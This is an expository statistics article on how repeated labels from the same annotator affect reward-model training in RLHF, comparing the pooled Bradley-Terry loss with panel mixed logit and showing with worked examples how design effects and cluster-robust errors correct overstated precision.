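# Repeated judgements from the same annotator in preference data: random effects, reward-model training and error bars

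## Preference labels and the pooled reward model

Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to bring a model's answers closer to what people want. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Each annotator usually compares many pairs.

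Suppose 20 annotators give 500 labels each. The usual training method treats the resulting 10,000 rows as separate pieces of evidence. This is correct if the annotators are interchangeable, because it then makes no difference who answered. But if each annotator has a fixed habit, such as always picking the longer answer, that person's last 499 labels mostly repeat the first, and the data contain closer to 20 pieces of evidence about people in general. Real annotators fall somewhere between these extremes. The design effect measures where they fall, and is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance computed as if the labels were independent.

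When the training method ignores who gave which label, the reward model may estimate something other than what its builders wanted. Even if it estimates the right thing, the stated margin of error may be too small. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

### How people produce pairwise labels

A pairwise label is a judgement that one of two responses to a prompt is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers collect these labels. An annotator chats with a model, sees two replies and marks a preference on a scale, which may have five points with a tie in the middle, or eight points to force a choice. Teams commonly reduce the mark to a binary label before training, so "slightly better" and "far better" count the same. Many developers buy the labels from vendors, who manage the workforce and deliver the data in weekly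 batches. A typical contract might run for six weeks.

A large preference dataset can come from a small number of people. In the best-known early example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. Their reward-model data covered 33,000 training prompts, and a contractor ranked four to nine responses to each. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairwise labels, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The dataset therefore had at least 198,000 labels, or roughly 5,000 per contractor if all 40 took part.

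Ouyang and colleagues encountered a narrower kind of dependence between labels, among comparisons from the same ranking. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because comparisons from the same ranking are highly correlated. In a ranking of nine responses, for example, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. They solved the overfitting by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same training batch. But their loss has no term for the contractor, so it treats two rankings by the same person on different prompts as if different people had made them.

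An annotator can also be an AI model. Lambert writes that nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems. An AI judge that labels a whole dataset is the extreme case of repeated judgements, because one annotator provides every label and only the budget limits how many there are. Collecting more labels from that judge gives a very precise estimate of its own preferences but no information about how far they are from people's.

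### The Bradley-Terry model and the pooled loss

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that someone prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, so a score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps. Economists would recognise this as a binary logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes reward-model training as maximum likelihood for a choice model.

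In practice the scores come from a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. The team behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a recent open collection of human preference data, started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model and trained it this way, with a scaled version of the Bradley-Terry loss. The ordinary version, for N labels in which someone preferred $y_k^+$ to $y_k^-$ on prompt $x_k$, is

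$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_k, y_k^+) - r_\theta(x_k, y_k^-)\big).$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. A label adds 0.31 to the loss if the network scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. Some codebases average over the labels instead of summing, which doesn't change the best-fitting scores.

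This is the pooled loss, and the annotator's name appears nowhere in it. The name drops out at one particular step. Start with people who may disagree: annotator i has private scores $u_i(x, y)$ and prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(u_i(x,A) - u_i(x,B))$. If $S_i$ is the set of labels that annotator i gave, the loss with names attached is a double sum:

$$-\sum_{i}\,\sum_{k \in S_i} \log \sigma\big(u_i(x_k, y_k^+) - u_i(x_k, y_k^-)\big).$$

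If one shared function $r_\theta$ replaces every $u_i$, each term still depends on the prompt and the two responses but no longer on $i$, so the double sum becomes the single sum above. Shuffling the annotator names in the data file would therefore not change the reward model. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) make this replacement for a whole group in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They give each annotator a separate utility, average the annotators' choice probabilities into a "pooled win probability", and fit one reward to the average.

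The pooled loss makes two assumptions. The first is that all annotators share the same scores, which affects what the network learns. The second is that the rows are independent, because summing their log probabilities treats the probability of the whole file as the product of the row probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this second assumption among those of the Bradley-Terry model, as independence across pairs with "no annotator effects", and adds that real data often violate the assumptions on that list. With enough annotators, minimising the pooled loss still finds the scores that best fit the average choice probabilities, even if each person's labels are strongly correlated. The textbook standard error is then wrong, however, because it treats the 10,000 rows as independent.

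The pooled loss also weights annotators by how much they label, by default. An annotator with 2,000 labels has twenty times the weight of one with 100. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* refers partly to this weighting when it warns that pooling many evaluators "does not recover a neutral 'human preference'". The result depends on who was sampled and how often, as well as on the loss.

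### What the scores are for

A reward model has two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model to raise its expected score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model, but its loss has the same logistic form and sums over labels in the same way. Public leaderboards also fit the Bradley-Terry model, but with a score for each language model instead of each response.

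Both uses search for high scores, so they can magnify small mistakes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that under strong optimisation even a small gap in score between two responses can shift a large amount of probability from one to the other. If the gap was only sampling noise from 20 people, the language model will have learned the noise. A common defence is to subtract a multiple of the score's estimated uncertainty before optimising. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) discuss this under reward hacking in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. If the uncertainty estimate wrongly assumes that the labels are independent, the subtraction will probably be too small.

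### Independence given a person's tastes, and independence across the dataset

"The labels are independent" can mean two things, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

Conditional independence means that once an annotator's tastes are known, the outcome of one comparison gives no more information about that annotator's next one. The remaining randomness, such as a careless click or a near-tie that could go either way, is independent from one comparison to the next. The model Dong and colleagues use has this property because it adds a new random disturbance to the annotator's fixed utilities each time.

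Marginal independence means that, for someone who doesn't know the annotators' tastes, no label in the file helps to predict any other, including another label from the same annotator. The usual standard error requires this form of independence.

Labels can be conditionally independent given the annotator without being marginally independent. Suppose every comparison is between a long answer and a short one. Half of all annotators like length and pick the long answer 80% of the time, while the other half pick it 40% of the time. Given the annotator, the picks are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. Across all annotators, the long answer wins 60% of the time. If labels were marginally independent, two labels from one random annotator would both favour the long answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The true probability is the average of 0.8² and 0.4², which is 0.40. Seeing an annotator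 pick the long answer once therefore raises the chance that they will pick it again from 60% to 67%, because the first pick is evidence about which group they belong to. The correlation between the two labels, called the intraclass correlation, ρ, is 1/6 here.

Human data can look a lot like this. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared the same 60 pairs of short stories, one by a model trained for extended reasoning and one by a model without that training. The reasoning models won 55.2% of the votes overall, but one student preferred them in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. If every student had independently chosen the reasoning model with the same 55.2% probability on each pair, individual rates would have had a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points. These two students were nearly four standard deviations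 above the average and nearly three below it. An ensemble of AI judges chose the reasoning model in 98.3% of the same pairs, and giving those judges more stories would not have revealed the disagreement among the students.

Panel mixed logit, the econometric model for repeated choices, draws each person's tastes once and holds them fixed over all of that person's choices. It therefore assumes that a person's choices are conditionally independent given those tastes, but not that they are marginally independent. Conditional independence is an approximation. Rankings violate it, as the InstructGPT team found, and so would fatigue or a shifting standard. Lambert mentions that people's preferences may shift as they label many examples in sequence.

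### What one might want to estimate

Whether this matters for training depends on what the scores should represent. Liu and colleagues argue that when annotators disagree, choosing this target is the central statistical difficulty, more so than fitting a richer model. Three targets matter most here.

The *average utility* of a response is the mean of annotators' underlying scores for it, so strength of feeling counts. The *share who prefer* one response to another is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator picks it. In that share, a mild preference can count for nearly as much as a strong one. A personalised assistant would need *one person's own scores*.

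The response that wins more comparisons can have the lower average utility. Suppose four fifths of annotators score A above B by 1 point, and one fifth score B above A by 6 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins about 58.5% of comparisons, but the average utility gap is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, in favour of B. A second population, in which everybody scores A higher by about 0.35, would produce the same 58.5%. The pooled loss is the same for both populations, and minimising it gives a gap of about +0.35 in each case. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that identical win rates can come from populations with different average utility, because the logistic curve is not a straight line. Neither ten times as many labels nor a better standard error would help, because here ignoring annotators changes what is estimated.

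If the target is the share, the pooled loss works much better. It fits a single score function to win rates, which is close to the target provided the mix of labels matches the population of interest. The remaining problem is mostly precision. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for groups of raters who share a vendor or working conditions. In its model, correlation doesn't change the average shift in the labels but reduces the effective sample size.

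The answer to the opening question therefore depends on whose preferences are being estimated. For one annotator's scores, the evidence is that person's 500 labels, plus whatever the other 19 annotators' labels suggest about someone new. For the wider public's preferences, the number of annotators, 20, matters a great deal. If a company only wants to know what these 20 people prefer, conditional independence is enough and 10,000 is a fair count.

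### Two remedies

One remedy is to add annotator-specific terms to the reward model, usually as random draws from a population distribution, and estimate them along with its other parameters. The other is to keep the reward model unchanged and correct its standard errors, with a formula or a resampling scheme that treats each annotator's labels as one block.

Modelling individual annotators and resampling by annotator can be used together, because they serve different purposes. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) takes a finished reward model and fits each person's own conversion from its scores to their ratings, pulling that conversion toward the population average when the person has given few ratings. On PRISM, a public dataset that records who gave each rating, this cut the error in predicting people's ratings by 8.58% compared with one conversion for everybody. Raj then resampled whole users instead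 of single ratings and got a 95% interval for that reduction of 7.59% to 9.42%.

In the short-story study, whether GPT-5 clearly beat the older GPT-4o depends on how the margin of error is calculated. GPT-5 won 60.0% of 140 votes. Treating the votes as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 68%, a clear but modest win. The researchers instead fitted a model with random effects for both annotators and story pairs, and checked it with bootstraps by annotator and by pair. Their interval runs from 43.4% to 77.5%, which leaves open whether readers prefer GPT-5 at all. Some of the extra width comes from the comparison having only 20 story pairs, but in 12 of the study's 18 fitted models the annotators varied more than the pairs did.

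## How panel mixed logit models repeated choices

Market researchers and transport planners dealt with repeated judgements decades before anyone trained a reward model. Finding willing respondents is expensive, so their surveys usually ask each person to make several choices. They analyse these choices with a panel mixed logit model, called "panel" because the data contain several observations of each person and "mixed" because the model averages ordinary logit probabilities over a range of possible tastes.

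In *Mixed Logit*, Train (2012) traces the first applications of mixed logit to two models of car demand from 1980. Those models used market shares, so the researchers had to average over tastes only once, for the whole market. Faster computers and better simulation methods later made it practical to do this for each person in a sample.

### From one choice to all of a person's choices

For their t-th label, annotator i compares responses A and B. Each response has a list of features, such as its length, tone and number of errors, and $d_{it}$ is the features of A minus the features of B. The annotator has a vector of tastes $\beta_i$, with one weight for each feature. The utility of A minus the utility of B is $\beta_i \cdot d_{it}$ plus random noise.

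Mixed logit assumes that the noise in each response's utility follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel terms follows a logistic distribution, so the probability that the annotator picks A is

$$P(\text{A} \mid \beta_i) = \sigma(\beta_i \cdot d_{it}).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with personal scores. Once the tastes are known, the noise is independent from one label to the next, so the probability of everything annotator i did is a product. If $P_{it}(\beta)$ is the probability of the label that the annotator actually gave, the product over all $T_i$ labels is

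$$S_i(\beta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} P_{it}(\beta).$$

The researcher doesn't know $\beta_i$. Panel mixed logit treats it as a random effect, a draw from a population distribution $f(\beta \mid \theta)$, where θ usually contains the mean and spread of each taste. Averaging the product over all possible tastes gives the panel likelihood of one annotator:

$$L_i(\theta) = \int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T_i} P_{it}(\beta)\Big] f(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta.$$

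The log-likelihood of the dataset is the sum of $\log L_i(\theta)$ over annotators. It depends on which annotator gave each label, because labels from the same annotator go inside the same integral. Shuffling the annotator names across labels would change the log-likelihood but not the pooled loss.

A small example shows what the formula does. Suppose every comparison is between a cautious answer, A, and a blunt one, B. For half of the annotators the utility difference is +2, so they pick the cautious answer 88.1% of the time. For the other half it is −1, and they pick it 26.9% of the time. The average over annotators is 57.5%. With only two types, the integral is an average of two numbers, so the probability that a random annotator picks A twice is

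$$\tfrac12(0.881^2 + 0.269^2) = 0.424.$$

### Drawing fresh tastes for every choice

There is a tempting shortcut, which is to average over tastes separately for each label and then multiply:

$$L_i^{CS}(\theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \int P_{it}(\beta)\, f(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta.$$

Economists call this the cross-sectional likelihood. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) point out in *Model fit vs prediction performance* that it differs from the panel likelihood only in taking the product over a person's choices outside the integral instead of inside it.

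In the cross-sectional version, an annotator gets new tastes before every label, so someone who preferred caution on the last prompt is no more likely than anyone else to prefer it on the next. The probability of picking A twice falls to 0.575² = 0.330. The gap between the panel and cross-sectional versions grows over longer runs. A randomly chosen annotator picks A ten times in a row with probability 14% in the panel version and 0.4% in the cross-sectional one.

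For two labels, Hess and van Cranenburgh show that the difference between the likelihoods equals the covariance, across the population, of the probabilities of the two choices. Here the covariance is 0.424 − 0.330 = 0.094. Dividing it by the variance of a single label, 0.575 × 0.425 = 0.244, gives an intraclass correlation, ρ, of about 0.38. Fixed tastes are the only source of this correlation, because the noise is drawn independently for each label.

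The panel likelihood equals the product of a series of forecasts, each using the person's earlier choices. The probability that an annotator first chooses A is 0.575. After one A, the probability that the same annotator chooses A again is 0.738, because the first choice makes it more likely that the annotator is one who likes caution. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.424, the panel likelihood of two A choices.

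Repeated labels also make it much easier to learn how tastes vary. If each annotator gives one label and 57.5% choose the cautious answer, the data fit both the two-type population and a population in which everybody has the same utility difference of 0.30. A second label from each annotator would distinguish them, because 42% of annotators would choose the cautious answer twice in the two-type population, compared with 33% in the uniform one. When the comparisons vary in their features, single choices contain some information about the spread of tastes, but not much. Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, ran over 16,000 estimations on simulated data and found this spread difficult to recover from cross-sectional data alone.

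### Estimation by simulation

With normally distributed tastes the integral has no exact formula, so researchers approximate it with random draws. This method, maximum simulated likelihood, works as follows:

1. Choose trial values for θ, for example a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each taste.
2. For annotator i, draw R taste vectors $\beta^1, \dots, \beta^R$ from $f(\beta \mid \theta)$.
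3. For each draw, calculate the logit probability of every label the annotator gave, and multiply these probabilities together.
4. Average the R products.
5. Take the logarithm of the average, and add up the logarithms over all annotators.
6. Adjust θ to raise the total, and repeat until it stops rising.

In symbols, the computer maximises

$$SLL(\theta) = \sum_i \log\Big[\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{t=1}^{T_i} P_{it}(\beta^r)\Big].$$

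Multiplication has to come before averaging. Swapping steps 3 and 4 would give the cross-sectional likelihood.

The simulated average in step 4 is unbiased, but its logarithm is biased because the logarithm is a curved function. The bias shrinks as R grows. Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, explain that if R rises faster than the square root of the number of observations, the estimator is as good in large samples as one that computes the integral exactly. The software's default R is a reasonable starting point. In an example from the manual for *cmxtmixlogit*, the panel mixed logit command in the statistics package Stata, the default is 594 points for 500 people with three choices each. The manual advises refitting the final model with more points, say 1,000, and checking that the estimates change little compared with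 their standard errors.

Preference datasets may need far more draws than this, because a survey respondent might make a dozen choices, whereas an InstructGPT contractor supplied thousands of pairwise labels. After 5,000 labels like those in the example, one annotator's utility difference is known to within about ±0.06. If tastes have a standard deviation of 1.5, at most 3% of random draws fall inside that range, and the rest contribute almost nothing to the average. With five tastes known equally well, a draw would fall inside all five ranges about once in 40 million tries. To use panel mixed logit on such data, a team would have to concentrate its draws near each annotator's likely tastes or use a different approximation.

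### Inferring one person's tastes

Once the researcher has an estimate of θ, Bayes' rule gives the likely tastes of each annotator:

$$h(\beta \mid \text{labels of } i) = \frac{S_i(\beta)\, f(\beta \mid \theta)}{L_i(\theta)}.$$

The annotator's expected taste is the weighted average of the draws already simulated, with each draw's weight proportional to its product from step 3.

In the two-type example, an annotator with no labels has an expected utility difference of 0.5, the population average. After the annotator picks A once, the probability that they belong to the +2 group rises from 50% to 77%, and the expected difference rises to 1.30. After a second A, it rises to 1.74. An annotator who has picked A once and B once has an expected difference of 0.04, well below the population average, because people in the −1 group are closer to indifference and so pick one of each more often.

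The estimate stays between the population mean and the value implied by the annotator's own labels, and it moves away from the mean as labels accumulate. This pull toward the mean, called shrinkage, prevents absurd conclusions from short records. For example, if an annotator chose A both times, those two labels alone would imply an infinitely strong preference for caution.

In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, Revelt and Train (1999) measured how quickly estimates of a customer's tastes improve as more choices are observed. They simulated 50 datasets of 300 customers each, choosing among three options, with two tastes that varied across customers with a standard deviation of 1. When the researcher knew only the population distribution, the average error in estimating a customer's taste was 0.8. One observed choice reduced it to 0.72, ten to about 0.45, twenty to 0.35 and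 fifty to 0.25, so the first ten choices reduced the error more than the next forty.

### Refrigerators and electricity suppliers

*Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices* (Revelt and Train, 1998) made the panel version standard. It studies how households choose appliances when their electricity company offers a rebate or a loan on efficient models. A companion paper on refrigerators, *Incentives for Appliance Efficiency in a Competitive Energy Environment* (Revelt and Train), describes a survey of 401 Southern California Edison customers. Each customer made 12 choices between two refrigerators, then up to four choices among three. The refrigerators differed in price, running cost and financial incentive. The survey produced 6,081 choices, about 15 per person.

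The estimated tastes varied widely across customers. On average, customers would pay $2.46 more for a refrigerator that saved them $1 a year, with a standard deviation across customers of $1.81. Apart from the money involved, the utility's offer of a rebate had an average effect of almost zero (0.022, with a standard error of 0.212), but the standard deviation across customers was 1.30. Revelt and Train suggest that some people read a rebate as proof that the savings are real, while about as many take it as a sign that the product can't sell on its merits. A single shared coefficient would probably have been near zero too, and an analyst might have concluded that the offer itself didn't matter to any customer.

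In the model's simulations, the existing rebates persuaded 8.5% of refrigerator buyers to switch to an efficient refrigerator, and zero-interest loans would have persuaded 22.6% at a similar cost per switch. These forecasts depend on how many people have tastes strong enough to make them switch, so they require the whole distribution of tastes, not just the mean.

Revelt and Train assumed that tastes follow normal distributions, which extend without limit in both directions. Their estimates for the interest rate imply that about 14% of customers would prefer to pay more interest. Brownstone and Train describe how this assumption can distort forecasts. In one of their own models, raising the price of large petrol cars by 20% increased the predicted number of buyers. They switched to log-normal distributions, which keep a taste on one side of zero, for features that everybody should like or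 dislike.

In Revelt and Train's electricity study, 361 customers chose among four hypothetical suppliers, 8 to 12 times each. According to *Stated Choice Experiment*, a class exercise that uses the same data, most of them made all 12 choices. The suppliers differed in price, contract length and whether they were the local utility, another familiar company or an unknown one. The average customer would pay about 2.5 cents more per kilowatt-hour to stay with the local utility rather than an unknown firm, a large premium when suppliers charged around 7 to 9 cents. The average customer also disliked long contracts, but estimates that assume normally distributed tastes imply that about 31% of customers preferred them.

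Revelt and Train left out each person's last choice and tried to predict it. Using the population distribution alone, their model gave the chosen supplier an average probability of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a random guess among four. Adding the customer's earlier choices raised the average to 0.50. The forecast improved for 260 customers, by an average of 0.26, and got worse for 101, by an average of 0.12. This is encouraging for personalised reward models, because about ten choices were enough to make a large difference. But they described each supplier with a handful of features they had designed themselves, and the differences between two chatbot answers are much harder to list.

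### Why the pooled coefficient is too small

In the two-type example the average utility difference is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The pooled loss ignores the types and looks for one score gap that reproduces the overall share of 57.5%. That gap is

$$\log\frac{0.575}{0.425} = 0.30.$$

This shortfall is called attenuation and comes from the shape of the logistic curve. If every annotator had a utility difference of 0.5, 62% would pick A. If half had a difference of 2 and the other half −1, the average would still be 0.5, but the overall share picking A would fall. The first half's share would rise by 26 percentage points, while the second half's would drop by 35, because the curve is steeper between −1 and 0.5 than between 0.5 and 2.

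Brownstone and Train explain the same effect in terms of noise. Logit coefficients measure utility in units of the random noise. In a model with one set of tastes, differences between people become part of that noise, so the unit is larger and the coefficients are closer to zero. They surveyed households in California about hypothetical petrol, electric, methanol and natural-gas vehicles and used one choice among six options from each of 4,654 households. The coefficient on price was −0.185 in ordinary logit and −0.264 in mixed logit, and the coefficient on driving range rose from 0.350 to 0.517.

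For normal tastes there is a convenient approximation. Suppose the utility difference has mean μ and standard deviation τ across annotators. The logistic curve σ(u) looks much like a cumulative normal curve with the same slope at zero. If we replace one with the other, the variation in tastes and the noise are both normal, and their variances simply add. The pooled gap is then roughly

$$\delta_{\text{pooled}} \approx \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\tau^2/8}}.$$

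The two-type population has μ = 0.5 and τ = 1.5. For a normal population with the same mean and spread, the formula gives a pooled gap of 0.36 and numerical integration gives 0.35. The two-type population has a pooled gap of 0.30, so the gap depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its spread. When tastes are normally distributed, the pooled gap always has the same sign as the average utility difference, but a lopsided population can reverse the sign, as in the earlier example where a majority had a mild preference and a fifth strongly preferred the opposite.

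If attenuation shrank every gap by the same proportion, it would matter little for choosing between responses, because their order would stay the same. Brownstone and Train found something close to this for many features. The ratio of the price coefficient to the range coefficient was 0.529 in ordinary logit and 0.511 in mixed logit, and they conclude that researchers who need only such ratios can do without a mixed model. They add that Revelt and Train's appliance study also found smaller coefficients in ordinary logit. But not every ratio in the vehicle data was this stable. The coefficient on luggage space, a feature on which tastes varied widely, more than tripled, from 0.501 in ordinary logit to 1.702 in mixed logit.

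Uneven attenuation is more worrying for a reward model. Suppose annotators compare two candidate answers with the same reference answer but not with each other. Everyone agrees that the first is better than the reference by 0.5. The second is better by 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across annotators. The formula gives pooled scores of 0.5 for the first and about 0.37 for the second, so a best-of-N search would choose the first even though the second has the higher average utility. In this example, the pooled loss has the unintended effect of penalising controversial answers.

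Developers whose target is the share who prefer a response might want that penalty.

Repeated labels don't cause attenuation. In the two-type population, minimizing the pooled loss estimates the same value, 0.30, whether 10,000 people give one label each or 20 people give 500 each. Only the precision differs. If its assumptions hold, panel mixed logit handles both attenuation and the dependence between labels. It handles attenuation by estimating the distribution of tastes, from which one can calculate the average utility, and dependence by treating people as the independent units.

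### How general the model is

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that mixed logit models, as a class, can closely approximate random utility models. In a random utility model, each person picks the option with the highest utility, and the researcher can't see everything that determines that utility. For any such model and any tolerance, however small, there is a mixed logit whose choice probabilities are within that tolerance of the model's for every set of options under consideration. The theorem requires utility to be bounded and continuous, the number of options to be limited, and exact ties to have zero probability.

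The proof approximates the true utility function by a polynomial and adds a little Gumbel noise, which turns a deterministic choice into a logit probability. The polynomial's random terms become the random tastes. McFadden and Train say the result extends easily to sequences of choices. The model for a sequence mixes over a product of logits, as the panel likelihood does, and can also let each choice depend on earlier ones.

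McFadden and Train note two limits of the theorem. It doesn't specify which features or which family of taste distributions to use, or how many terms a good approximation needs, though they cite simulation studies in which fairly simple families captured complicated patterns. Also, a good approximation may exist but be impossible to estimate, because different parameter values fit equally well or because the estimates grow without bound.

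Reward models face a further problem, because the theorem guarantees a match only to choice probabilities, and the two-type example shows that these don't determine the average utility. The theorem also allows the features to be whatever functions the approximation needs. A large neural network could plausibly supply such features, but a short, hand-picked list might not.

### Whether tastes stay fixed

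Panel mixed logit assumes that an annotator's tastes stay the same from the first label to the last. Revelt and Train thought this reasonable for the electricity survey because customers answered all the questions in one sitting. Annotators' tastes have more time to change over a six-week contract, and they may judge a coding answer by different standards than a poem.

Hess and Rose (2009), in *Allowing for intra-respondent variations in coefficients estimated on repeated choice data*, questioned the assumption and extended the model so that tastes could also vary between one person's choices. On survey data about travel routes, their extended model outperformed the standard one. Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, write this kind of model as

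$$\beta_{it} = \mu_i + \gamma_{it}, \qquad \mu_i \sim N(\zeta, \Sigma_B), \qquad \gamma_{it} \sim N(0, \Sigma_W).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the person's usual taste and $\gamma_{it}$ is a temporary departure from it. The matrix $\Sigma_B$ measures variation between people, and $\Sigma_W$ measures variation within a person. Setting $\Sigma_W$ to zero gives the standard panel model. The cross-sectional model is the case where $\Sigma_B$ is zero, so everyone has the same usual taste and only the temporary departures vary.

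Temporary variation in a person's tastes weakens the correlation between their labels. Suppose each annotator in the two-type example has a usual taste of +2 or −1, plus a random deviation drawn anew for each label with a standard deviation of 1. The overall share who pick A barely changes, from 57.5% to 57.4%, but ρ falls from 0.38 to 0.30. An analyst who assumed fixed tastes of +2 and −1 would overestimate how consistently each annotator chooses.

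The evidence so far suggests that tastes vary more between people than within them. *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) cites earlier work in which most of the variation was between respondents, and allowing for variation within them improved the fit further. The two kinds of variation are hard to separate, as Hess and Train's simulations showed. All the methods they tried could recover variation between people if the sample was large enough, but when tastes also varied within people, only the slowest method could recover both kinds adequately.

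Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the predictive abilities of mixed logit models*, used simulated and real data to compare a model that fixes each person's tastes with one that lets them vary between choices. Letting tastes vary did not significantly improve predictions of individual choices, even when the simulated tastes varied a lot and each person made many choices, and it took at least seven times as much computation. Fixed tastes therefore look like an acceptable simplification for someone who only wants to predict an annotator's next label.

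They are less reliable for learning about the population. Hess and van Cranenburgh point out that the panel likelihood can account for similarity among a person's choices only by making tastes differ more between people. If some of the similarity comes from habit, the estimated spread of tastes will be too large, and predictions for new people will be less accurate.

In records of 11,022 trips by 373 people, a mixed logit fitted far better than a plain logit but predicted worse for people outside the estimation sample. It gave the mode of travel they actually chose an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for plain logit. One reason is that people usually return home by the same mode they set out with, which has little to do with stable tastes. With shortened records, the mixed logit predicted single choices better until there were somewhere between 10 and 15 choices per person.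 In a survey about vaccines, with five choices per person in estimation, mixed models predicted single choices slightly better than models without varying tastes, but only 2% to 8% of the improvement in fit carried over to these predictions. The mixed models predicted clearly better when they could use a person's own earlier choices, as in the electricity study.

A general-purpose reward model mostly serves people who did not label its training data, and its annotators have labelled far more than 15 pairs each. A large improvement in panel fit is therefore weak evidence that adding annotator effects would help new users. The relevant test is whether these effects improve predictions for annotators left out of the training data.

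If only the margin of error matters, there is no need to assume that each annotator's tastes are fixed. A cluster-robust standard error allows for any dependence among one annotator's labels, whether from taste, habit or fatigue. It doesn't change the estimate, so the pooled gap in the two-type example would still be 0.30.

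## How much repeated labels overstate precision: the variance calculation

The ordinary standard error is too small by an amount that depends on the number of annotators, the number of labels each one gives, and how strongly one person's labels correlate. The calculation is shortest for a win rate, and most of it also applies to the coefficients of a reward model.

### The design effect for a win rate

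Suppose J annotators each compare m pairs of answers, one from model A and one from model B, and record a 1 whenever they prefer A's. A single label has variance v. Two labels from the same annotator have covariance ρv, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, and labels from different annotators are independent. The total of one annotator's labels contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is mv + m(m − 1)ρv. The win rate adds up J of these totals and divides by Jm, which gives

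$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{win rate}) = \frac{v}{Jm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The fraction in front is the textbook variance for Jm independent labels, and the bracket is the design effect, which economists call the Moulton factor. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, point out that this factor grows in proportion to the number of observations per cluster (here, labels per annotator), so a tiny correlation can cause a large error.

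Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Jm}{1+(m-1)\rho} < \frac{J}{\rho}.$$

As m grows, the effective sample size approaches J/ρ but never reaches it. With 20 annotators and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the limit is 200. If each annotator gives 10 labels, the 200 labels are equivalent to 105 independent ones. At 50 labels each, 1,000 labels are equivalent to 169, and at 500 each, 10,000 are equivalent to 196. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels therefore adds about as much information as one label each from 27 new annotators. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the 10,000 labels would be equivalent to 1,669 independent ones.

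Because of this ceiling, a study with too few annotators can't reach the precision it needs by collecting more labels from them. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) calculates how many judgements an evaluator needs to detect that people prefer one model to another. If the true win rate is 56%, about 731 judgements give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Lee assumes the judgements are independent and describes the results as best-case limits. With ρ = 0.1, 20 annotators could never supply the equivalent of 731 independent judgements. The study would need at least 74 annotators, or 106 if each gave 20 labels, for a total of 2,120 labels.

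The same limit applies when a language model answers a test question several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers questions spread evenly in difficulty from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the model's average score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. In the notation above, ρ is 1/3, so repeated answers to one question are equivalent to at most three independent answers.

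### From a win rate to a reward coefficient

A reward model has coefficients instead of a single win rate. Annotator i's taste for one feature, such as caution, is $\beta_i$, which has mean β and variance τ² across the population. Each label carries information I about the coefficient. In a logit model, I is the average of $p(1-p)d^2$, where p is the probability of the choice and d is the difference in the feature between the two responses. It is about 0.25 when d is always 1 or −1 and the choices are close to even.

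If annotator i's m labels were analysed on their own, they would give an estimate equal to $\beta_i$ plus noise with variance of roughly 1/(mI). When all annotators see the same mix of comparisons, the pooled estimate is roughly the average of these individual estimates. Its variance therefore has one part from noisy labels and another from the choice of people:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{1}{JmI} + \frac{\tau^2}{J}.$$

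This approximation assumes that tastes are close enough together for the logistic curve to be nearly straight over their range.

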